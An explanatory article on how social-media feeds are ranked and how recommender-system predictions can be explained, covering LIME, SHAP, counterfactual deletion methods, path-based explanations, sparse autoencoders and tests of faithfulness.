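# Explaining social-media ranking algorithms before, during and after training

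## How is a social-media feed ranked, and what could explaining it mean?

A social-media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X shows to a user who opens it. Software called a recommender system picks the posts and puts them in order. Platforms use one because there are far more posts than anyone will read. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds.

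Around 2010, Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined a score for how much the user cared about the poster, a weight for the type of post (photos above text, for instance) and the post's age. Engineers had written every part of it by hand, so reading the formula was enough to explain a ranking. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes this history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Facebook soon moved to machine learning, in which software uses records of past behaviour to estimate what each user is likely to do with each post. Nobody had written down the reasons for any particular estimate.

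### One post's way through the system

The large platforms keep their code mostly private, but their systems look alike from outside. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray reconstructed the common design in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, using company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Suppose someone posts a video of a flooded street, and a user in the same town who does not follow that person opens the app.

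Automated moderation filters first check the video for material such as nudity, copyright violations or health misinformation. A filter can remove the video from the pool, typically for all users at once, or flag it to be ranked lower later. Every stage after this one is personalized to the user.

The next stage, candidate retrieval, narrows perhaps millions of posts to about 500 that might interest the user. In a feed made up mostly of followed accounts, the candidates are mostly those accounts' recent posts, so the flood video would not be among them. Other feeds search more widely. YouTube's homepage and Instagram's Explore page use a smaller model that is related to the final ranking model but takes less computing power. Hutchinson (2026) reported in November, in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, that LinkedIn uses embeddings made by a large language model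 to help find posts from people a user does not follow. An embedding is a list of learned numbers that represents a user or a post, and similar users and posts have similar lists. Later stages cannot recover the video if retrieval misses it.

The surviving candidates go to the ranking model, the trained model at the centre of the system. For each one, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it, hide it and so on. These recorded reactions are called engagement, and the model learns from past engagement. Narayanan summarises the logic as a question: how have people like this user reacted to posts like this one? He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates engagement records for more than half a million videos.

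What counts as "like this user" is the hard part to explain. Narayanan illustrates this with matrix factorization, a technique that became famous through a contest Netflix opened in 2006 with 100 million film ratings. Given only a table of who rated what, the method finds a set of hidden attributes that roughly reproduces the table. One attribute may correspond to "funny" and another to "informative", but the method doesn't label them and can predict well without labels. The entries of a modern embedding are unlabeled in the same way.

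The system then turns the predictions into one number per post. In its simplest form the score is

$$S(u,p)=\sum_{a\in A} w_a\,P(a\mid u,p)$$

Here *u* is the user, *p* is the post, *A* is the set of reactions the platform counts, and *a* is one of those reactions, such as a like. *P*(*a* | *u*, *p*) is the ranking model's estimate of the probability that *u* will react with *a* if the feed shows *p*. The action weight *w*ₐ sets how much that reaction counts toward the post's score, *S*(*u*, *p*). The system sorts the candidate posts by score, from highest to lowest.

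People at the company usually choose the action weights, though Thorburn and colleagues note that some platforms let software tune them towards a goal such as retention, or vary them from user to user. A reaction that signals dislike gets a negative weight. Real formulas also include terms that are not predictions of engagement, such as a penalty for posts that the moderation stage flagged as probable low-quality news. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms adjust the weights frequently.

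Comparing the flood video with a photo of a cake shows why the weights matter for explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a hide counts −20.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(hide) | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood video | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Cake photo | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

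With the higher reply weight, the flood video ranks first, even though the user is twice as likely to like the cake. Halving that weight reverses the order without changing any prediction. A perfect account of the ranking model would therefore not explain the reversal.

Sorting by score treats each post separately, so it can fill the screen with posts from one author or about one news story. A last step therefore reorders the list for variety. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping the number of similar videos in a given stretch. The user sees the top of the reordered list, often with advertisements mixed in by a separate recommender system.

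A feed's ranking pipeline can be described on one page, and Thorburn and colleagues and Narayanan are both right that there is nothing mysterious about it. The individual probabilities are harder to explain, and they are also small. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Asking why a post came first therefore often means asking why the model predicted a 3% chance of an unlikely reaction to that post and a 2% chance of the same reaction to the next one.

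### What people want to know

"Explain the algorithm" can be a request for at least four different things, and an answer to one is often useless for the others.

A user who finds the flood video at the top of the screen wants to know why the feed chose that post and why it was shown to them. The video's author usually wants to know why so few people saw it. Both want what the research literature calls a local explanation, an account of a single output. *Explainability in Music Recommender Systems* (Afchar, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example, in which a service recommends an artist because the listener already plays similar ones. Engineers also ask for local explanations when they investigate a recommendation that has gone wrong. The video author's question is harder to answer than the user's, because a post can fail at any stage and for thousands of users at once, each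 with a different list of competing posts.

A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, across many outputs. An engineer wants one before releasing a new model, a regulator when checking for systematic bias, and an author when trying to learn what kind of post spreads. Nobody can hold a whole ranking model in mind. In *Machine Learning Interpretability*, a survey of the field, Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019) doubt that the average person's short-term memory could manage a model with more than five parameters. A global explanation therefore has to leave most of the model out, and what it may leave out depends on its purpose. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) say people need to know only enough for the task at hand.

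Regulators and journalists also ask why the system is built as it is. *Explainable AI*, a set of course slides by Pastor, lists the intention and business model behind an AI product among the things that can be opaque, alongside its data and its learned function. Analysing a trained model cannot reveal its designers' motives. The evidence for those is in memos, meeting notes and the memories of staff. YouTube, for example, ranked videos by the likelihood of a click until 2012, then switched to expected watch time because the old target had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. This history explains why YouTube's feed favours what it favours without describing any model's internals.

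How the feed affects people is mostly a researcher's question, though it underlies much of the political interest in feeds. Answering it takes experiments. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a line of studies in which browser extensions reorder people's feeds as they scroll, for instance to reduce partisan animosity. Such studies can show how a change in ranking affects the people who receive it, but they have trouble measuring effects that spread to other people. As Narayanan points out, an experiment on users relies on one user's behaviour being independent of another's, and a harm to democracy would reach the control group as well. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post also learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what there is to rank. A researcher could know every number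 in the ranking model and still be unable to predict this change.

These questions can also be about either the model or the data. Afchar and colleagues imagine a listener asking why a service recommended a track. An answer about the model might be that the track has the highest probability of being played alongside the listener's history. The listener may well then ask why people play those songs together, which is a question about the data, meaning the behaviour the model has summarised. Afchar and colleagues call it a widespread fallacy to explain the model when the real aim was to explain the data. It is easy to make the same mistake with a feed. If the flood video ranks high because people in the town stopped to watch it, their behaviour explains more of the ranking than the model does.

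### Before, during and after training

The difference between data and model leads to a common way of sorting explanation methods, by when they apply. The best-known version is probably in Bahador Khaleghi's series *The How of Explainable AI* (2019), published on Towards Data Science, which has one part each on pre-modelling explainability, explainable modelling and post-modelling explainability. Pastor still teaches the scheme under those names and cites Khaleghi. Kim and Doshi-Velez had already divided their 2017 tutorial into methods for use before, during and after building a model. Carvalho and colleagues published the same division, as pre-model, in-model and post-model, five days before Khaleghi's last article came out.

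Before training, analysts study the data by plotting and summarising them and looking for typical and untypical cases. They also document where the data came from and choose inputs that a person can understand. For a feed, the data are mainly the engagement log.

During training, the thing to explain is the model. Engineers can build an interpretable-by-design model, whose calculation can serve as the explanation, such as a short list of rules or a sum in which each input makes a separate, visible contribution. They can also constrain a more complex model, for example so that a higher value of some input can only raise the prediction. But Sokol (2023) warns that a model its engineers can read may mean nothing to people without their expertise, and most users of a feed lack that expertise.

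Post-hoc explanations are produced after training by a separate method that examines the finished model. The method may alter the inputs and observe how the output changes, or fit a simpler model that imitates the original. Most research has focused on this stage because post-hoc methods can explain existing models without rebuilding them. Khaleghi called the two earlier stages relatively minor areas of interest by comparison.

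Kim and Doshi-Velez cautioned that their categories were neither exclusive nor exhaustive. The categories follow the stages of building a model, so a feed's retrieval rules, action weights and reordering step don't fit naturally into them. The scheme also assumes that the data exist before the model, but a platform's earlier rankings determine which posts people have the chance to react to, and those reactions become training data.

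### Faithfulness and plausibility

Because a post-hoc explanation comes from outside the model, it can be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about software that processes language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did.

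An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. An app might tell a keen runner that it showed them a post "because you like running", when deleting every running post from their history would not change the prediction because it actually depended on what other people in the same town were watching. A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. "Entry 212 of your embedding is unusually high" might be entirely faithful, but it would convince nobody.

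Platforms have a reason to care more about plausibility than faithfulness. Narayanan notes that Netflix and Spotify found recommendations more persuasive when they came with a reason. Afchar and colleagues list persuasiveness as a recognised goal of explanation in recommender research, but observe that it may conflict with transparency. Asking users whether they find an explanation helpful measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

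Faithfulness is harder to test than its definition suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that it should be a matter of degree, since a strict yes or no may be an unrealistic standard. That leaves open how to measure the degree, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the runner's history holds fifty liked posts about running, the prediction does depend on them, and the explanation names five. One established measure, sufficiency, keeps only those five and tests whether the prediction stays high. If it does, as it may well, the explanation passes. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes the five and tests whether the prediction falls. The other forty-five posts keep it high, so the explanation fails.

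Both results are correct, because "these five likes were enough" and "without these five likes you would not have seen this" are different claims, and it was unclear from the explanation which one was meant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that whoever runs the test has to justify the choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. For example, a user deciding which old likes to delete needs the second claim to be true.

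## How do methods that explain an already trained ranking model work?

Post-hoc methods that change a model's inputs differ in how they use the results. A case small enough to test every change illustrates the difference.

Suppose a ranking model has only two facts about a user, that they liked post A and that they liked post B. It uses these to predict the chance that the user will like a new post. The numbers below are invented.

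| Past likes left in the history | Predicted chance of a like |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| A only | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.06 |
| A and B | 0.11 |

The real history contains both likes, so the real prediction is 0.11. How much of that is due to A depends on whether B is already there. A adds 0.08 on its own but only 0.05 after B, perhaps because the two posts were about the same thing. Both figures follow from the table, so a method has to choose between them or combine them.

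### Dividing a prediction among past likes

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near one particular input. Researchers call the imitation a local surrogate. For a recommendation, the software makes many copies of the user's history with random likes deleted and runs the model on each copy. It gives less weight to copies with more deletions, because they are less like the real history. Then it fits a weighted sum to the results:

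$$g(z)=c_0+c_A z_A+c_B z_B$$

Here *z*<sub>A</sub> is 1 if like A is in the copy and 0 otherwise, and likewise for *z*<sub>B</sub>. The coefficients *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the explanation. If each deletion halves a copy's weight, the best fit to the four rows above gives *c*<sub>A</sub> = 0.060 and *c*<sub>B</sub> = 0.020. If all copies count equally, it gives 0.065 and 0.025. Someone has to choose how fast the weight falls, because the model doesn't determine it.

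SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the past likes and the payoff is the prediction. The share of like *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* likes, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of that group, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the history contains only the likes in *S*. The bracket is what *i* adds to the prediction when it joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the likes in *S* come before *i*. So the Shapley value is what a like adds to the prediction on average when the likes are added to an empty history one by one in random order.

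Two likes can be added in two orders. A adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.065. B adds 0.04 or 0.01, so its value is 0.025. The two values sum to 0.09, which is exactly the difference between the prediction with both likes and the prediction with neither. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to sum to this difference. Here they are 0.060 and 0.020, and their sum, 0.08, is 0.01 too low.

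The formula requires a lot of computation, since a history of 50 likes has more than a quadrillion subsets. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) sorted each user's items into ten clusters and computed Shapley values for the clusters, which leaves 1,024 combinations. An earlier study they cite used 12 features. Clustering makes the calculation feasible, but the explanation can then name only a cluster, not the particular like that was responsible.

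### Deleting past actions

A Shapley value can differ from the effect of a deletion. Deleting A from the real history lowers the prediction by 0.05, from 0.11 to 0.06, although A's Shapley value is 0.065. So a user who wants to know what to undo needs a counterfactual explanation.

Suppose a post needs a predicted chance of at least 0.08 to appear in the feed. Deleting the like of A lowers the new post's chance to 0.06, which removes it from the feed. Deleting the like of B lowers it only to 0.10, so the post stays. The smallest deletion that works is therefore A alone, and the explanation is "without your like of A, you would not have seen this". The explanation depends on the threshold as well as on the model. If the threshold were 0.05, the user would have to delete both likes. If it were 0.105, deleting either one would be enough, so there would be two equally good explanations.

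With hundreds of past actions, finding the smallest set is a hard search problem. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) solves it exactly for one kind of recommender system. The system stores users, items, reviews and categories as points in a network, and a user's actions as links from that user to other points. It scores items using a random walk that starts at the user, follows links at random, and occasionally jumps back to the user. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends there, called personalized PageRank. The top recommendation is the highest-scoring item that the user hasn't yet interacted with.

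PRINCE avoids trying every set of actions because deleting a user's actions changes only the links that lead out of that user. Routes that start at a neighbouring point and never pass through the user stay as they were. The software can therefore compute scores from each neighbouring point once, with all the user's actions removed, and reuse them. To see whether a rival item could replace the current recommendation, it gives each action a contribution:

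$$c_i=W(u,n_i)\,\bigl[\mathrm{PPR}(n_i,\mathit{rec}\mid A)-\mathrm{PPR}(n_i,\mathit{rec}^{*}\mid A)\bigr]$$

In this formula, *A* is the set of all the user's actions, and "| *A*" means that the software has removed them. *W*(*u*, *n*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the walker goes from user *u* to point *n*<sub>i</sub>, and PPR is the PageRank score of the current recommendation *rec* or the rival *rec*\*, for a walk that starts at *n*<sub>i</sub>. An action with a large positive contribution favours the current recommendation over the rival. The algorithm deletes actions from the largest contribution downwards until the remaining contributions no longer add up to a positive number. It does this for every possible rival and keeps the smallest set of deleted actions it finds.

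In the paper's toy network, the recommended item scores 0.160 and the rival 0.085. The user's two actions contribute 0.095 and −0.022. Deleting the first action makes the sum of contributions negative, and the rival then scores higher, 0.110 to 0.078.

Ghazimatin and colleagues tested PRINCE on data from Amazon and Goodreads, a book review site. PRINCE found smaller sets of actions than simpler rules, such as deleting the actions with the highest individual scores. In a study, paid online workers found its explanations more useful than ones that trace a path through the network. However, the proof that its sets are the smallest possible holds only for recommenders that use this kind of PageRank, and many do not.

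Later methods gave up the guarantee so that they could cover more kinds of model. ACCENT, made for neural networks, estimates the effect of each past action with influence functions, which trace a prediction back to training data. LXR, by Barkan and colleagues, trains a second model, the explainer, to predict which past actions matter, so it doesn't need a separate search for each recommendation.

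The LXR explainer takes a user's history and one recommended item and returns a mask, which assigns each item in the history a number between 0 and 1. A high number means the recommendation depends heavily on that item. During training, the explainer generates masks, the recommendation model scores the altered histories, and the results are used to update the explainer. The recommendation model's parameters stay fixed because it is the model being explained. A penalty on the size of the mask keeps the explanation short. Once trained, the explainer can produce a mask for a new user in a single calculation.

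Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) re-implemented eleven counterfactual methods in *From Top-1 to Top-K* and tested them under the same rules, with 500 randomly chosen users per dataset. In one test, each method selected a set of a user's past actions to delete, and they counted how often a recommended item then dropped out of that user's top three. The recommendation model was matrix factorization, the hidden-attribute technique from the Netflix contest.

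| Method | MovieLens (films) | Yahoo (music) | Amazon (fashion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 14% success, 10.3 deletions | 17%, 4.0 | 21%, 0.4 |
| ACCENT | 18%, 1.0 | 27%, 0.9 | 26%, 0.5 |
| LXR | 81%, 11.2 | 71%, 2.5 | 74%, 1.8 |

LXR's lead comes partly from deleting more films. MovieLens users in this dataset have about 95 films on average in their history, and LXR typically deleted more than a tenth of them, while ACCENT deleted one on average. The comparison also used PRINCE outside the PageRank systems it was designed for.

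A second test makes the comparison fairer by having every method rank the whole history by importance and then deleting a tenth of it at a time, most important first. LXR still did best, but by much less than in the first test. With its ranking, a recommended film was still in the top three at 13% of the steps on average, compared with 15% for LIME, 18% for SHAP and 19% for ACCENT.

The methods above alter the user's history. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) instead finds the smallest change to an item's attributes that would reverse the decision to recommend it. This is closer to what a creator wants to know when their video isn't shown to people. But it only explains why one item was recommended to one user, and the creator wants an explanation that covers thousands of users.

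### Why an order is harder to explain than a score

In a feed, a post usually competes with other posts rather than against a fixed threshold, and those posts' scores also depend on the user's history. Suppose a rival post scores 0.105 when like A is in the history and 0.05 when it is not, regardless of like B. The new post ranks higher, with 0.11 to the rival's 0.105. Deleting A removed the new post in the threshold example, but here it lowers both scores, and the new post still ranks higher, with 0.06 to 0.05. Deleting B lowers the new post's score to 0.10, so the rival ranks higher.

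So A explains the score better, while B explains the order better. Attribution also depends on which of the two we are explaining. If we apply the Shapley formula to the gap between the two posts instead of the new post's score, A gets 0.010 and B gets 0.025.

Researchers on search engines met this problem first. They adapted LIME to ask why one document ranks above another, and approximated whole rankings with simpler rankers. As Varasteh and colleagues point out, those methods do not apply to rankings that differ from person to person. Their own method extends LXR to pairs. In its basic version, it computes one mask for the higher-ranked item and one for the lower-ranked item, and combines them for each past action *i*:

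$$m_i=t_i\,(1-c_i)$$

Here *t*<sub>i</sub> is how much the action supports the higher item and *c*<sub>i</sub> is how much it supports the lower one. An action that supports both, like A in the example, gets a low score. A stronger version trains the explainer on pairs from the start. Its single training target rewards masks that widen the gap between the two items when only the marked actions remain. It also rewards masks that keep the higher item's score up when only its supporting actions remain (sufficiency) and bring the score down when those actions are removed (comprehensiveness), two properties that Shanklin and colleagues found could conflict.

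To test it, Varasteh and colleagues took each user's top recommendation and a random item from places 2 to 10, then deleted items from the user's history in order of importance until the two changed places. On MovieLens, with a neural network as the recommendation model, the pair-trained explainer reversed the order for 92% of users, with 21 deletions on average. Plain LXR reversed it for 82% with 30 deletions, and LIME for 61% with 38. The pair-trained version did best in five of the six combinations of dataset and model, and ACCENT did best in the sixth.

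In one illustration, an invented viewer's top recommendations include *Alien* and, lower down, *Braveheart*. According to the explainer, their order would reverse if the viewer had not liked *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*. Other space films in the viewer's history, such as *Apollo 13*, got much lower scores, which most people probably would not have guessed.

An explanation that lists three films is useful, but the average one listed 21, which is too many. Another difficulty is that popular items can account for many of the reversals. A crude baseline that deleted the most popular items in the history, without using the model, still reversed between 56% and 74% of pairs, though it needed more deletions. When Varasteh and colleagues kept the most popular 15% of items out of the explanations, the share of reversible pairs on the Yahoo music data fell from 87% to 24% for one model.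 An explanation that depends on the user never having seen *Titanic* may be correct, but it describes a very unusual user. Some reversals may also be impossible. A system trained on mainstream American tastes might rank *Barbie* above an Iranian art film whatever the user deletes.

Nguyen and colleagues extended their tests from pairs to whole lists. In the list-level test, a method must find a single set of deletions that displaces all of a user's top recommendations at once, and it is scored on the share actually displaced. A second measure gives more weight to changes near the top of the list. PRINCE and ACCENT cannot produce such a set. On MovieLens, LXR displaced 79% of the top three with about 16 deletions and 75% of the top five with about 19. It had needed about 11 deletions to explain a single film in the top three.

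Some recommendation models use the whole network of users and items, and for these the sets of interactions to delete can become very large. Two methods that did well at changing the recommendations had to delete tens of thousands of interactions on the film and music data. GREASE, a method made for such models, deleted 85 on average to explain a top-five list in the fashion data, where a typical user has five or six interactions, so most of the deleted interactions must have belonged to other people. Such an explanation may be faithful to a model that learns from everybody, but a user can't act on it.

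These experiments also rank films, songs or products by a single prediction. Explaining why one post ranked above another in a real feed would require applying such a method to the weighted sum of predictions, then accounting separately for the reordering.

### Explaining a feed from what the user can see

All of these methods require running the model on altered histories, which platforms can do but their users generally can't. *FAIRY* (Ghazimatin, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2019) instead builds explanations only from information that the user can look up.

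FAIRY builds a network of what the user is connected to on the platform, such as the accounts and topics they follow, the posts they have upvoted, and the people who wrote those posts. Any path from the user to a post in the feed is a possible explanation if every step on it happened before the user saw the post. In the paper's example, a user of the question-and-answer site Quora is puzzled to see a post about bombs. One path runs from the user to the topic Health, which they follow, then to a post under that topic, then to its author, who also asked the question about bombs.

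One post can have anywhere from a few thousand to millions of such paths, so the hard part is choosing among them. Ghazimatin and colleagues recruited 20 users of Quora and 20 of the music site Last.fm. Over two months, these users reported 2,410 feed items that had no obvious connection to them. They also compared pairs of paths and said which was more relevant and which was more surprising. A ranking model learned from those judgments to pick good paths, using simple clues such as how many followers a person on the path has or how specific a topic is. On both platforms, the model matched people's choices better than three existing methods for finding connections in networks of facts.

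The study measured plausibility. A path can exist without having influenced Quora's decision, and nobody outside Quora could check. The FAIRY paper acknowledges this and offers its paths as a substitute when the platform can't or won't give the real reason. Paths can also reveal information about other people. Ghazimatin (2021), in *Enhancing Explainability and Scrutability of Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a book about addiction that a site recommends because the user follows Alice, who follows the topic of addiction. Shortening the explanation to "because you follow Alice" protects Alice but removes the informative part. PRINCE, from the same research group, avoids the problem by naming only the user's own actions.

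### Looking for concepts inside the model

The methods described so far don't examine the model's internals. Newer work uses a technique from language model research to try to interpret them, particularly embeddings, whose individual entries have no meaning on their own.

The idea behind it is that a model can store more concepts in an embedding than the embedding has entries, which researchers call superposition. Suppose an embedding has 64 entries. Each concept, such as a taste for horror films, can be a direction in the 64-dimensional space, meaning a particular pattern across all the entries. Several hundred directions fit if they can overlap a little, and the overlap does little harm as long as each user has only a few strong tastes. Superposition would explain why looking at entry 12 alone is useless, since that entry is part of hundreds of patterns.

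A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to undo the overlap. It turns the embedding *x* into a much longer list *h*, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W'h+b'$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network learns *W*, *W*′, *b* and *b*′ by making the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

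The left-hand term measures how much the rebuilt embedding differs from the original. The right-hand term adds up the entries of *h*, so it penalises using many of them, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers call each entry of *h* a feature, and ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing.

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, tried this on a model that predicts the next film a person will watch. They trained the model on viewing histories alone, recorded the 64 numbers inside it after each film, and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the recordings. They then used genre labels to find the feature that best matched each genre. The correlation between a genre and its best feature averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the model's original 64 numbers. It was 0.71 for Horror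 but only 0.29 for Crime. Some features matched categories outside the genre list, such as Japanese animation, films of the 1980s and the *Star Wars* series.

A feature can correlate with a genre without the model using it, so Klenitskiy and colleagues changed features while the model was running. Setting the science-fiction feature to a high value filled one user's list with science fiction, and setting it below zero removed science fiction from another's. Across all test users, a genre's share rose steadily as the value of its feature increased. Moderate changes mostly reduced accuracy by less than 10%. These results are much better evidence than correlation alone that the feature does what its name suggests.

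A simpler method, a classifier trained on the same 64 numbers with the genre labels supplied, matched the genres more closely (0.7 on average) than the autoencoder did and steered the recommendations about equally well. The classifier is probably the better tool for an engineer who already knows which concept to look for. The autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

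Adding an autoencoder does not suit every trained model. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) placed one in the middle of two film recommenders, so that every recommendation had to pass through its features. The first recommender kept 95% of its original accuracy with 32 active features per user, measured by how many held-out films appeared in the top 20. The second lost much more. One way of choosing which feature to turn up worked on the first recommender and failed completely on the second. Some concepts were also spread over more features than others, with tags such as "Quentin Tarantino" belonging to a few features and "boring" to a great many.

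A method can rebuild an embedding accurately and still change the recommendations, because those come from combining a user's embedding with an item's. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) therefore adds a training term that preserves the predictions. On two recommenders, it found features for genre, popularity and trends over time. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses such features to control popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular.

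Another problem is that a larger autoencoder tends to split a broad concept into fragments. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) used a nested version on embeddings of Amazon fashion products. The first five features must reconstruct the embedding as closely as possible on their own, as must the first ten, and so on up to fifty. The early features came to represent broad product categories and the later ones finer distinctions. Some features responded to women's products, and changing them shifted the balance between women's and men's items in the recommendations but left most of each list unchanged. The training data contained no category labels, so the model had learned the distinction from shopping behaviour.

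With real users, nobody has the correct list of concepts to check the features against, so Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, created data for which the answer was known. They defined 75 patterns of shopping behaviour, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", gave each of 100,000 invented shoppers between two and six of them, and had a language model write matching purchase histories. They then trained a recommender on the histories and an autoencoder on the recommender's user embeddings. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns (97%), compared with 59% for independent component analysis, an older statistical technique, and 52% for a method based on clustering. Working out how much of each pattern a given shopper had was harder, and the autoencoder scored 0.58, when the best possible method of its type would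 have scored 0.78.

The autoencoder's advantage was smaller on real data. Kozaczuk and colleagues had a language model read the histories of people who did and didn't activate each feature, then name the feature. They then searched for audiences by description. On purchase records from about 5,000 Americans, they looked for people who had recently become parents or moved house. The top of the autoencoder's list contained 5.3 times as many such people as a random sample would, compared with 4.75 times for independent component analysis. On film ratings, clustering ranked people about as well as the autoencoder did, but left more of the right people off the list.

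The material given to the language model also limits the quality of the names. Kozaczuk and colleagues looked for the five features that best describe fans of *Jurassic Park*. Clustering gave five variations on comedy. The autoencoder's features were more varied and included "1990s B-grade sci-fi action", but none mentioned dinosaurs.

Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that being able to search embeddings in plain words makes it easier to infer sensitive facts about the people they describe, such as a new baby, from numbers that nobody could read before. It could also help an auditor find out that a model has learned such a fact, and help its engineers remove it.

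## How faithful are those explanations to the model?

Engineers can check a recommendation against what the user did next, but they have no record of the model's true reasons to check an explanation against. Afchar and colleagues, several of whom work at the music service Deezer, don't expect the industry ever to have such a record. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by deleting the inputs that an explanation names, running the model again and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

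### Deleting what the explanation names

The usual version is the step-by-step test that Nguyen and colleagues used, which deletes a user's past actions in the explainer's order of importance. Its score is the share of steps after which the recommended item is still near the top of the list:

$$\mathrm{POS}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\mathrm{rank}(i;x^{(t)})\le K\bigr]$$

*T* is the number of steps and *x*<sup>(t)</sup> is the history after step *t*. The term in the sum is 1 if item *i* is still among the top *K* and 0 otherwise. A low score means the explainer found the actions that mattered. Deleting the least important actions first should instead give a high score.

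A ranking unrelated to the model would score about the same if reversed. On MovieLens, reversing the rankings raised LXR's score for the top three from 13% to 50% and LIME's from 15% to 60%, so both methods clearly capture something about the model. But on the Amazon fashion data, LIME scored 14.7% and 15.0% in the two directions, and ACCENT did slightly worse than its own ranking reversed. Histories in that dataset are very short, so there is little to rank.

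*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) compares ten explainers on three recommendation models: matrix factorization; a variational autoencoder, which compresses a user's history into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it; and neural collaborative filtering, which combines matrix factorization with a neural network. The table gives the score defined above for eight of the explainers, using MovieLens and the top five places. Lower scores are better.

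| Explainer | Matrix factorization | Variational autoencoder | Neural collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |
| SPINRec without sampling | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.210 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| LIME | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.306 |
| SHAP with clusters | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 |

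SPINRec is the team's own method, and some team members also built LXR. Cosine similarity is a crude rule that picks the past films most similar to the recommended one, without testing any altered history. It still beat ACCENT and the clustered version of SHAP on all three models. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values faster by using the network's gradients, did far better than the clustered version, so the clustering probably contributed more to that version's poor results than the Shapley values did.

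Nguyen and colleagues tested four of these explainers on matrix factorization with the same film data. For the top five, they found the same order (LXR, LIME, ACCENT, SHAP) but much smaller gaps. But the order depends on the recommender. On the fashion data, LIME did best by a wide margin when the recommender was a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct a user's history from a noisy copy.

A person reading an explanation would see two or three reasons rather than a full ranking, so Barkan and colleagues also tested deleting only the two items that each explainer ranked highest. Even when they deleted SPINRec's top two, the recommendation stayed in the top five for 69% to 98% of users, depending on the model and dataset. After four deletions, it stayed there for 46% to 91%.

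They also tried keeping those two items and deleting everything else. With matrix factorization on MovieLens, the recommended film kept 80% of its original score, whereas deleting only those two had left 97%. The explanation therefore does much better on sufficiency than on comprehensiveness. The 80% somewhat overstates how good the explanation is, though, because keeping only two films picked by clustered SHAP, the weakest method, still preserved 65% of the score.

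### Histories that no user has

Deletion tests also have a flaw. By the last steps of a test, only a handful of a MovieLens user's 95 or so films are left, a kind of history that was rare or absent in training. If the recommendation drops out then, the score does not show whether the deleted films mattered or the model just behaves oddly on such histories.

Barkan and colleagues raise a related problem with comparing a user to an empty profile. Modern recommenders also learn from what people have not watched, and this comparison misses that. SPINRec instead starts from another real user's history and gradually blends it into the history being explained, adding up how strongly the prediction responds to each film along the way. It repeats this for about ten other users. But the blend also creates strange inputs. Halfway through, every film that only one of the two people watched has the value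 0.5, which never occurs in a real history.

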